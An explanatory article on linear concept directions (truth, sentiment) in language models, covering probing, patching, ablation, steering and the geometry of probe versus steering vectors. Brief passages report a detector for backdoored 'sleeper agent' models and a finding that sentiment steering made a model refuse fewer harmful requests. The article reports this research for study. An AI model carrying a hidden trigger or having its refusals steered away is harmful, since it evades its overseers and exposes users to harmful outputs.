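# Linear representations of truth and sentiment in language models, and their relation to label geometry in in-context learning

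## Hidden states, label words and the tools used to study them

A language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To make a prediction, it computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers who record these vectors have repeatedly found that the vectors for true and false statements lie apart along a single direction, and the vectors for praise and complaint lie apart along another. Such a direction is a *concept direction*. The general idea that models represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists this hypothesis among the field's core but unproven assumptions.

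A model that sees a few labelled film reviews and then a new one can often name the new review's label. To do this, it must produce vectors for positive and negative reviews that differ in a way its last step turns into the right label word, such as "positive" or "negative". The prompt determines the label words, so the direction along which sentiment varies may differ from the direction that leads to the right word.

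### One prompt through a transformer

*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "I like this movie. Sentiment:" as its running example. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. The splits differ between models, and one word can become several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four. The model then converts each token into a vector, called its *embedding*.

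These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds at one token position after one layer is a *hidden state*. For a sense of scale, Gaperon, the model under study in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it, so that, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation,

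$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the output of attention and $m_\ell$ the output of the MLP. The running sum at each position is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a channel through which layers communicate: whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it.

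Attention consists of many *attention heads* that work in parallel. Each head takes information from the residual stream at some positions and adds a vector to the stream at another. Because the heads' outputs are added together, researchers can calculate what a single head contributed to a hidden state, or remove that contribution and see what changes.

Information only flows forwards through the text, so the hidden state at "like" cannot depend on the later word "movie". Only the hidden state at the final colon can depend on the entire prompt, which makes it the natural place to look for the model's answer. Yang and colleagues take their hidden states from that position.

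The last step, the *unembedding*, turns the final layer's hidden state at the colon into a prediction. The model has one *unembedding vector* for every token in its vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the *dot product* of its unembedding vector with the hidden state: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A function called softmax then converts scores into probabilities,

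$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(E_v \cdot h)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(E_{v'} \cdot h)},$$

with $E_v$ the unembedding vector of token $v$ and the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

In an invented example with three dimensions instead of thousands, the hidden state is $(2, 1, 0)$, the unembedding vector of "positive" is $(1, 0, 1)$ and that of "negative" is $(-1, 1, 0)$. The two words score 2 and −1, and the gap of 3 makes "positive" about twenty times as probable as "negative". The gap can also be computed directly from the *label-difference direction*, which is the unembedding vector of "positive" minus that of "negative". This is $(2, -1, 1)$, and its dot product with the hidden state is 3. "Positive" and "negative" are the *label words*, the tokens that name the classes, but the model scores every other token too. If "good" has the unembedding vector $(1, 1, 0)$, it scores 3, higher than either label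 word. A human reader might accept "good" as an answer, but a test that only counts the label words marks it wrong.

The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths as well as their directions. *Cosine similarity* removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by both lengths, so it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite). For $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$, the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, which gives 0.96. In spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, two random directions usually have a similarity close to 0, so even a modest value can be meaningful. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) compared a random direction with five fitted sentiment directions in a small GPT-2 model, and the similarity never exceeded 0.024.

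### Prompts with and without examples

"I like this movie. Sentiment:" is a *zero-shot* prompt because it contains the text to classify but no worked examples. An in-context prompt puts labelled examples before that text, as in "A dull, lifeless plot. Sentiment: negative. I laughed all the way through. Sentiment: positive. I like this movie. Sentiment:". *In-context learning* is the performance of a task from such examples without any change to the model's weights. The examples change the hidden state at the last colon, because attention can bring in information from them.

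The examples also determine the label words. If they had ended in "bad" and "good", the review would be just as favourable, but the correct answer would correspond to a different unembedding vector.

Much of the sentiment research uses the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of one-sentence film reviews (10,662 according to Tigges and colleagues) in which human annotators rated the sentiment of every phrase. Research on truth uses short statements that are indisputably true or false, such as "Paris is a city in France" and "Paris is a city in Japan", sometimes with a request to label them "TRUE" or "FALSE".

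Given a hidden state from any of these prompts, one can ask whether a researcher can decode the label from it, whether the model uses that information, and whether the information leads the model to output the right word. These questions are easy to confuse, and each calls for different tools.

### Whether a researcher can decode the label

The standard tool is a *linear probe*, a linear classifier fitted to hidden states. For example, a researcher could append "Sentiment:" to each of a thousand reviews and record the hidden state $h$ at the colon after some middle layer. Fitting the probe to 800 of these states means finding a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that $w \cdot h + b$ is above zero for positive reviews and below zero for negative ones. Accuracy on the other 200 shows how well a flat boundary divides the two groups. In two dimensions, with $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, a hidden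 state of $(3, 1)$ gives 2 and counts as positive, while $(1, 2)$ gives −1 and counts as negative. The vector $w$ is also a candidate for the concept direction, although there are other ways to find one, such as subtracting the average hidden state of one class from that of the other.

Researchers favour linear probes because a more complicated classifier might compute the label itself from other information in the hidden state. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, raises this concern, noting that a complex probe may pick up features that the network never uses. Even a linear probe needs a baseline. One option, which Barez and colleagues recommend, is a control task, in which researchers assign random labels to the inputs and fit the same kind of probe again. If the probe reaches 90% on sentiment and 60% on random labels, its *selectivity* is 30 percentage points, and a good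 part of the 90% has nothing to do with sentiment. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. It shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point where the researchers took the hidden state, as *Excess Separability* (2026) cautions.

Many studies report *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two positive reviews score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative reviews score 0.6 and 0.1. The positive review scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

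Accuracy and AUROC can disagree. If a probe with its threshold at zero is applied to a new dataset where true statements score 5 and 6 and false ones score 2 and 3, it classifies every statement as true. With equal numbers of true and false statements, its accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is 1. The direction still separates true statements from false ones and only the threshold is wrong, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that a truth direction fails to generalise.

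Decoding is enough for some purposes. For example, a detector can work well even if no one has shown that the model relies on the decoded direction. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Its builders took the difference in average hidden state between paired prompts, such as a question about doing something dangerous with the answers "yes" and "no", and used it as the direction. The detector identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%.

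### Whether the model uses the information

Neural networks can encode information that their task does not require. In the synthetic experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when its values were random noise with respect to the task the network had learned. Probe accuracy therefore cannot establish which information a model relies on, and testing this requires changing a hidden state and observing the effect on the output.

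*Activation patching* does this by copying a hidden state, or some other internal value, from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. To study sentiment, researchers can run the model on "This movie was great" and save the hidden states. They then run it on "This movie was terrible", replacing one hidden state with its saved counterpart. If the score of "positive" rises relative to that of "negative", the saved hidden state was sufficient, in that prompt, to change the answer. They repeat this across layers and positions.

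Transplanting activations the other way, from the "terrible" run into the "great" run, tests whether a component is necessary for the original answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If two heads both carry the sentiment and either is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, while restoring one repairs the answer. Patching also traces only what differs between the two prompts, so the great/terrible pair can locate sentiment but not the components that represent the text being about a film. Tigges and colleagues use a narrower version, directional patching, which swaps only the part of the hidden state that lies along one direction.

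*Ablation* removes something instead of swapping it. To ablate a direction $w$, one subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

With $h = (3, 1)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the dot product is 4 and the squared length of $w$ is 2, so removing the component of $h$ along $w$ gives $(3, 1) - 2 \cdot (1, 1) = (1, -1)$, which has a dot product of zero with $w$. Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction in this way at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8b, on SST reviews that contain a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give about 50%. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%, so the drop did not come simply from removing a direction. If accuracy had not changed, that would have been only weak evidence that the model does not use the sentiment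 direction, since the model may hold the same information in more than one place.

*Steering* adds a vector $v$ to a hidden state $h$, giving $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Tigges and colleagues gave a model the start of a glowing film review and added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction while it generated the rest. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent. This is evidence of causal influence, but Barez and colleagues warn that one vector may shift several features at once or work through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

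### Whether it reaches the output as the right word

A model's hidden states can encode the correct label even when the model outputs the wrong word. Suppose, in two dimensions, that every positive review gives the hidden state $(0, 3)$ and every negative one $(0, -3)$, and that the label-difference direction, "positive" minus "negative", is $(1, 0)$. A probe separates the reviews perfectly, but every hidden state has a dot product of zero with the label-difference direction, so the two label words tie. If the hidden states were rotated to $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$, the correct label word would score higher than the other. Yang and colleagues use *separability* to mean that the hidden states of different classes can be told apart, and *alignment* to mean that they differ along the label-difference direction and that the label words outscore the rest of the vocabulary. A model that answers "good"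 to positive reviews and "bad" to negative ones uses sentiment, but it scores zero on a test that accepts only "positive" and "negative".

The *logit lens* applies the unembedding to an intermediate hidden state to show how close the model is to predicting a word at that layer. The hidden state usually goes through the model's final normalisation step first, as *MicroLens* (2026) specifies. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, applying the lens to the layer-20 hidden state at "Tower", in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. For classification, the proportion of examples in which the correct label word ranks first gives an accuracy for each layer, which can be compared with a probe's accuracy.

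The logit lens relies on middle layers arranging information the way the final layer does, which they don't always do. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. That paper's tuned lens first passes each layer's hidden state through a learned map that brings it closer to the final layer's format. Either lens can mislead about which information the model uses. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may be gone by the output, as Lincroft and colleagues note, and information that later layers depend on may never show up as a top-ranked token.

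## What it means for a language model to represent a concept linearly

The idea that concepts are directions is older than the transformer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace much of its prominence to a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues. In the word vectors of a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model, "king" minus "queen" came out roughly equal to "man" minus "woman". One could therefore do arithmetic with words:

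$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} \approx \text{queen}.$$

The regularity was uneven. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of the analogies in one test of this kind and fewer than 30% in a larger one, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS).

A word vector of this kind is also the same wherever the word appears, so it cannot represent the truth or sentiment of a sentence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of "bad" in "Not too bad actually". A hidden state depends on the preceding text, so it can differ between this use of "bad" and others, and the hypothesis in its present form is mostly about hidden states. Elhage's 2022 work on small toy networks popularised it as the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used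 the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

Papers differ in what they mean by the linear representation hypothesis. In the strong version, networks represent all the features they use as directions in activation space, so a single counterexample would refute it. The weak version requires only that they represent at least some features this way, which is almost impossible to refute.

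### Decoding, steering and a shared direction

The claim that sentiment is "linear" at layer 12 of a model may mean any of three things, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can recover sentiment at that layer. In the intervention sense, adding a vector at that layer turns a positive continuation into a negative one and changes nothing else. In the subspace sense, the difference between the representations of the positive and negative versions of a text points in the same direction for every text.

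Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others. Decoding a concept doesn't show that the model uses it, and steering can work on average but still fail on many individual prompts. Braun's results suggest that steering is linked to the shared-direction claim, since a single vector seems to control a behaviour better when a single direction describes it well. He steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality, using the average difference between paired examples in each dataset as the steering vector. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two classes were further apart along the average difference.

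The requirement to leave everything else unchanged is also hard to meet. Braun recounts a finding by Zou and colleagues that steering a model towards positive sentiment made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

### Concepts as pairs of words

To determine when the three notions coincide, Park and colleagues define a concept as any factor of variation that can change in isolation, and they specify each concept by pairs of output words. The concept male⇒female, for example, consists of pairs such as ("king", "queen") and ("man", "woman"). Two concepts are *causally separable* if every combination of their values exists. The concepts male⇒female and English⇒French are separable, since French has "roi" and "reine" for "king" and "queen". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word cannot be French and Russian at once.

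A concept $W$ has a direction $u_W$ on the unembedding side if the difference between the two unembedding vectors is a positive multiple of $u_W$ for every pair. This direction works as a probe, and the reason is short. In the softmax formula, the sum over the vocabulary cancels when one probability is divided by another, which leaves

$$\log \frac{p(\text{queen})}{p(\text{king})} = (E_{\text{queen}} - E_{\text{king}}) \cdot h = \alpha \, u_W \cdot h,$$

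with $\alpha$ a positive number that depends on the pair. The same direction predicts "queen" against "king" and "woman" against "man". Park and colleagues regard it as a cleaner probe than one fitted to data. If French text were mostly about men, a fitted probe for French could pick up maleness as well, whereas $u_W$ comes from word pairs that differ only in language.

On the hidden-state side, the relevant pairs are contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". A direction $s_W$ represents the concept if the hidden states of all such pairs differ by a positive multiple of it, where the pairs may change the odds of $W$ but not those of any separable concept $Z$. Park and colleagues prove that this direction satisfies

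$$s_W \cdot u_W > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad s_W \cdot u_Z = 0.$$

Adding $s_W$ to a hidden state therefore raises the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "roi" against "king", which makes $s_W$ an ideal steering vector. In general, $s_W$ does not point in the same direction as the probe $u_W$, and nothing so far requires it to.

### Why cosine similarity can mislead

Suppose a vocabulary has four words, with unembedding vectors $(0,0)$ for "king", $(1,0)$ for "queen", $(1,1)$ for "roi" and $(2,1)$ for "reine". The gender direction, from the male word to the female one, is $(1,0)$ in both languages. The language direction, from English to French, is $(1,1)$ for both sexes.

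To turn "king" into "queen", one can add the steering vector $(1,-1)$ to the hidden state, which raises the scores of "queen" and "reine" by 1 each and leaves those of "king" and "roi" unchanged. Adding the gender direction $(1,0)$, which is the probe for gender, also raises the score of "queen" by 1, but it raises "roi" by 1 and "reine" by 2, which shifts the output toward French. The cosine similarity between the probe and the steering vector is 0.71.

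That 0.71 has no bearing on what the model does. Multiply every unembedding vector by a matrix $A$ and every hidden state by $A^{-\top}$, the inverse of $A$ with rows and columns swapped:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The four words move to the corners of a square, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and a hidden state of $(2,1)$ becomes $(2,3)$. The score of "reine" is still 5, since it was $2\cdot2 + 1\cdot1$ and is now $2\cdot1 + 3\cdot1$, and all other scores stay the same for any hidden state. But the steering vector changes from $(1,-1)$ to $(1,0)$, which is identical to the probe, so their cosine similarity rises from 0.71 to 1. If the language direction had originally been $(10,1)$, the correct steering vector would have been $(1,-10)$ and the similarity 0.10, again with the same outputs.

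Park and colleagues point out that the training objective depends on these vectors only through the softmax probabilities. Training therefore does not favor one set of coordinates over another, so a cosine computed in the coordinates it produces may not mean anything.

### The causal inner product

They address this by choosing the geometry deliberately. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, such as the dot product, and it determines which vectors are perpendicular. A *causal inner product* makes all causally separable concepts perpendicular, as gender and language became in the square above. Park and colleagues prove that, if there are enough separable concepts to span the space, this inner product converts each concept's probe direction into its steering direction. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the resulting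 shared space.

To estimate the rule, they assume that if one draws a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French says almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

$$s_W = \mathrm{Cov}(E)^{-1} u_W,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(E)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, a record of how their coordinates vary together across the vocabulary. For the original four words,

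$$\mathrm{Cov}(E) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(E)^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix},$$

a multiple of $(1,-1)$. The formula finds the correct steering vector from the words alone. It isn't the only rule compatible with the assumption, and Park and colleagues say openly that they have no principle for singling it out.

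"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested these ideas on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts, mostly grammatical ones from BATS. For each word pair, the test computed the concept direction from the remaining pairs and checked whether the held-out pair lined up with it better than random pairs did. It did for every concept except thing⇒part, the relation between an object and one of its components. The French⇒Spanish direction, built from word pairs, also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the male⇒female direction did not. Steering the prompt "Long live the" along male⇒female made "queen" replace "king" as the top prediction, and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five. In a related test, steering along the same direction raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but barely changed those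 of "King" against "king".

They also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under their inner product, but this is the weakest part of the evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and rescaling by the inverse covariance can make them more so. The steering results are harder to dismiss because they concern the model's output.

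The framework originally covered concepts that have a natural opposite, such as truth and sentiment. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. extend it to concepts without one, such as whether a text is about an animal.

### Which representations count as the same

A change of coordinates can alter the cosine between two vectors without changing any of the model's outputs, so it matters which geometric facts are properties of the model and not of the coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ over which changes of coordinates count as only a different description of the same model.

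Some statements, such as "these pairs all differ by the same vector", stay true under any invertible linear change plus a shift. Statements about angles, including every cosine similarity, stay true only under rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. Statements about length, such as how strong an added vector is, stay true only under rotations and reflections.

Probes and steering vectors also transform differently. If every hidden state $h$ becomes $Bh$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Bv$, but a probe $w$ has to become $B^{-\top}w$ to keep giving the same readings. Because researchers store both as lists of a few thousand numbers, they can easily overlook this difference and take the cosine between them. Yao and colleagues accept that comparison if the researcher has fixed a notion of angle and says so. Adding a probe's weights to a hidden state requires a notion of length as well.

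The problem can arise within a single study. In their work on how models refuse requests, Arditi and colleagues used one difference in means in two ways. They added it to hidden states, where its length affects the result, and they removed the component of hidden states along it, where only the line it lies on matters. Both interventions worked. Yao and colleagues object that Arditi and colleagues reported results about two different mathematical objects as evidence for one "refusal direction".

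Yao and colleagues concede that a trained model comes with particular coordinates, so its angles are facts about that model. But they say these facts describe one training run, and anyone who wants to claim more has to show that the angles are stable across runs. This seems reasonable, and it applies to any argument that two truth or sentiment directions differ because their cosine is low.

### How many features fit

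A model presumably needs far more concepts than it has dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how far linear storage can stretch. They separate *linear representation*, in which the hidden state is a sum of feature vectors weighted by how strongly each feature is present, from *linear accessibility*, in which a linear probe can read each strength back out. For a text with two features, the hidden state is

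$$h = z_{\text{cat}}\, a_{\text{cat}} + z_{\text{happy}}\, a_{\text{happy}},$$

and a probe $b_{\text{cat}}$ returns $z_{\text{cat}}$ exactly if $b_{\text{cat}} \cdot a_{\text{cat}} = 1$ and $b_{\text{cat}} \cdot a_{\text{happy}} = 0$. The vectors for "cat" and "happy" need not be perpendicular to each other. Each only has to be perpendicular to the other's probe, which is the condition that Park and colleagues reached from word pairs.

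If feature directions had to be exactly perpendicular, a model could represent only one feature per dimension. If small errors are acceptable and at most $k$ of $m$ features are present in any one text, about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough. The errors from the $k$ active features can add up, so each feature may disturb a given probe by only $1/k$ of the permitted error. The typical overlap between random directions shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions, so reducing the overlap by a factor of $k$ requires $k^2$ times as many dimensions. The number of dimensions needed doubles when $m$ grows from a thousand to a million and quadruples when $k$ doubles.

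Garg and colleagues also prove that no linear scheme can do much better. Non-linear decoding needs only about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions, so linear probes require considerably more dimensions when a text expresses many concepts at once. These theorems show that there is room for a great many linear features, but experiments are needed to determine whether trained models use it this way.

One of the constructions gives another reason to be careful with cosines. Every probe works, even though each is almost perpendicular to its own feature's vector and the vectors of different features are almost parallel. This doesn't happen if all the vectors have lengths close to 1.

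### Days of the week

Language models represent some concepts in more than one dimension. For example, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) shows that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another.

A circle suits the days of the week because Sunday is next to Monday, whereas a line from Monday to Sunday would put them at opposite ends. Suppose day $k$ sits at $(\cos \tfrac{2\pi k}{7}, \sin \tfrac{2\pi k}{7})$ in some plane, with Monday as day 0. Moving three days ahead from any day is then a rotation by three sevenths of a turn. No single direction captures this structure. For example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same coordinate, 0.62, on the horizontal axis.

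A linear probe for "Monday or not" would still classify every day correctly. Monday scores 1 on the probe's axis and every other day scores at most 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 separates them. Linear probes can therefore be accurate for every value of a concept even when no single direction describes the concept's structure.

Lee and colleagues count the circle as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. Yao and colleagues see no conflict with linearity, because the circle lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear object just as a line is. The circle does rule out the claim that every concept occupies one direction. Lee and colleagues also list a case that no choice of plane would make linear, in which small recurrent networks encode a token's position in concentric shells.

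### Why predicting the next token might produce directions

The softmax formula partly explains why language models represent concepts linearly, because it makes the log-odds of any two words a linear function of the final hidden state. If favourable reviews consistently raise the odds of "great" against "awful" as the next word, their final hidden states must lie further along the direction from the unembedding vector of "awful" to that of "great". According to Lee and colleagues, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) develops this kind of explanation by showing that softmax combined with the usual training loss promotes linear structure.

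To account for this geometry, Wang (2026) proves in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* that a model which predicts accurately must place two reasonably frequent tokens close together if they occur in similar contexts, and far apart if they don't. The hidden state then acts as a set of coordinates for the distribution over next tokens. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, where the model was not told the groupings, the distances between groups had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the dissimilarity of their contexts. Wang also bounds the error of a linear probe on the hidden states, but the bound is useful only if linear scores can approximate the evidence for each class. It therefore helps explain when probes succeed but does not by itself guarantee that they will. The theory also ignores the effects of finite training data.

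The softmax formula and the results of Park and colleagues apply to the last hidden state before the unembedding, so they don't explain linear representations in the middle of the network. Yet most experiments find that probes and steering work best in intermediate layers, and several of the known non-linear representations come from the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Merullo and colleagues found a possible clue in GPT-J and OLMo 7B. A linear map could take a subject's intermediate hidden state to the object's final one for relations whose terms often occur together in the training data, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive. This is a correlation, and co-occurrence may not be the full explanation.

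### What makes the claim testable

Whether researchers find a linear representation can also depend on how they label the concept. Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looks like evidence of a non-linear representation. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes were trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

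Lee and colleagues conclude that the question "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" can't be answered as it stands. They propose that every claim should name a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. The feature is linearly represented at that location if some linear map predicts it with an average error below a tolerance fixed in advance. A claim that the model *uses* the feature also requires that a specified intervention change the output in the corresponding way. For example, "A linear probe on layer 12 of Pythia-2.8b classifies at least 90% of SST reviews correctly" is a claim of representation that an experiment could refute. Even if it were true, the same might not hold for product reviews, another layer or a newer model.

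## How a concept direction is found

Different methods of calculating a truth or sentiment direction can give different directions from the same hidden states. The common methods all start from hidden states recorded at one layer, usually at one token position. Most also need a label for each state, and one runs the model again to see how a change along the direction affects the model's output.

### Difference in means

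The simplest method takes hidden states from two labelled classes, averages each class and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\theta = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

If the classes are true and false statements, $\theta$ points from the average hidden state of the false statements to that of the true ones. To classify a new hidden state $h$, one checks whether $\theta \cdot h$ is greater than the same product at the midpoint between the two averages. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls this method, which has no settings to tune, mass-mean probing.

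Suppose that hidden states have two dimensions and follow

$$h = a\,(1, 0) + b\,(0.6, 0.8),$$

where $a$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $b$ is an unrelated feature, such as how formal the wording is, with values −2, 0 and 2. If all six combinations are equally common, the true statements are at $(-0.2, -1.6)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(2.2, 1.6)$, and the false ones at $(-2.2, -1.6)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0.2, 1.6)$.

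Formality averages to zero in both classes, so the class means are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. Their difference is a multiple of $(1, 0)$, which is the truth direction. But classifying statements along this direction gets only four of the six cases right, because it uses only the first coordinate, which formality also affects. An informal true statement has a first coordinate of −0.2 and a formal false one has 0.2, so both fall on the wrong side of zero.

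### Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis

Logistic regression takes the same labelled states and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $c$ so that

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

is high for true statements and low for false ones. Training minimises the average of $-\log p$ for the correct label, and the direction is $w$.

In the example, $(0.8, -0.6)$ separates the classes perfectly. It is perpendicular to the formality direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$, so formality has no effect on the score, which is 0.8 for every true statement and −0.8 for every false one. But the vector's cosine similarity with the truth direction is only 0.8.

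Without a penalty on large weights, logistic regression converges towards this separator. Once a boundary classifies every training case correctly, lengthening $w$ always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit while their direction approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes. Perfect separation is common because hidden states often have more dimensions than there are examples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that logistic regression perfectly separated the training examples for all 148 concepts it tested. Researchers often add a penalty on the length of $w$, which also changes its direction. If the classes are the same size and the penalty is very strong, $w$ points almost exactly along the difference in means.

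Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) makes the connection between the two directions explicit. It multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how hidden states vary among statements with the same label:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

In the example, the states in each class vary only along $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the variance of $b$ is $8/3$, so

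$$\Sigma = \frac{8}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has no inverse, because there is no variation at right angles to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The usual remedy is a small *ridge term*, a constant added to each diagonal entry. With 0.01,

$$(\Sigma + 0.01\,I)^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 128.3 \\ -95.6 \end{pmatrix} \approx 160 \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 \\ -0.60 \end{pmatrix}.$$

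Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the difference in means for the covariance within the classes, which gives the direction that best separates them. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression gives the same direction if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance and there is unlimited data.

The conversion also works in reverse. Multiplying $(0.8, -0.6)$ by the covariance matrix of all six states gives $(0.8, 0)$, the truth direction. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied this reverse step to 150 probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The resulting directions were almost identical to the difference in means, with a median cosine of 0.99 in both models. The original probe weights had median cosines of only 0.30 and 0.23 with the difference in means, and they were less stable when the training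 questions changed.

The direction that best classifies examples of a concept can differ from the direction that the concept occupies. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found the same trade-off in image networks. They made pairs of images that differed only in a feature such as an inserted timestamp, so they knew how that feature changed the network's activations. The difference in means was closer than the linear classifier to the direction of this change at every layer they tested, but the classifier separated the images better.

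The right choice depends on how the direction will be used, since a classifier's advantage may disappear on new data. If the unrelated feature ran along $(0, 1)$ in another dataset, with the same values of $b$, the scores would reverse, and $(1, 0)$ would get six out of six while $(0.8, -0.6)$ would get four. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the covariance correction only when the training and test statements come from the same dataset.

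The difference in means is clearly the better direction to ablate. Removing $(1, 0)$ from the six states makes the true and false states identical, so no probe can tell them apart. Removing $(0.8, -0.6)$ instead leaves the class means different, and a linear probe can still classify four of the six correctly. Marks and Tegmark cite a more general theorem by Belrose and colleagues. For two classes, removing a single direction eliminates all linearly decodable information about the label only if that direction is the difference in means. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments on truth, shifting hidden states along the difference in means usually changed the model's answers more than shifting them along the logistic regression direction.

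### Finding a direction without labels

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes unlabelled hidden states and returns the direction along which they vary most. Two-cluster k-means assigns each state to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats until nothing changes. The direction runs from one centre to the other. Both methods find the concept only if it accounts for much of the variation, and in the example formality varies more than truth:

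| Method | Direction | Cosine with truth direction | Correct out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 4 |
| Logistic regression (no penalty), LDA | (0.80, −0.60) | 0.80 | 6 |
| PCA | (0.74, 0.67) | 0.74 | 4 |
| Two-cluster k-means | (0.73, 0.69) | 0.73 | 4 |

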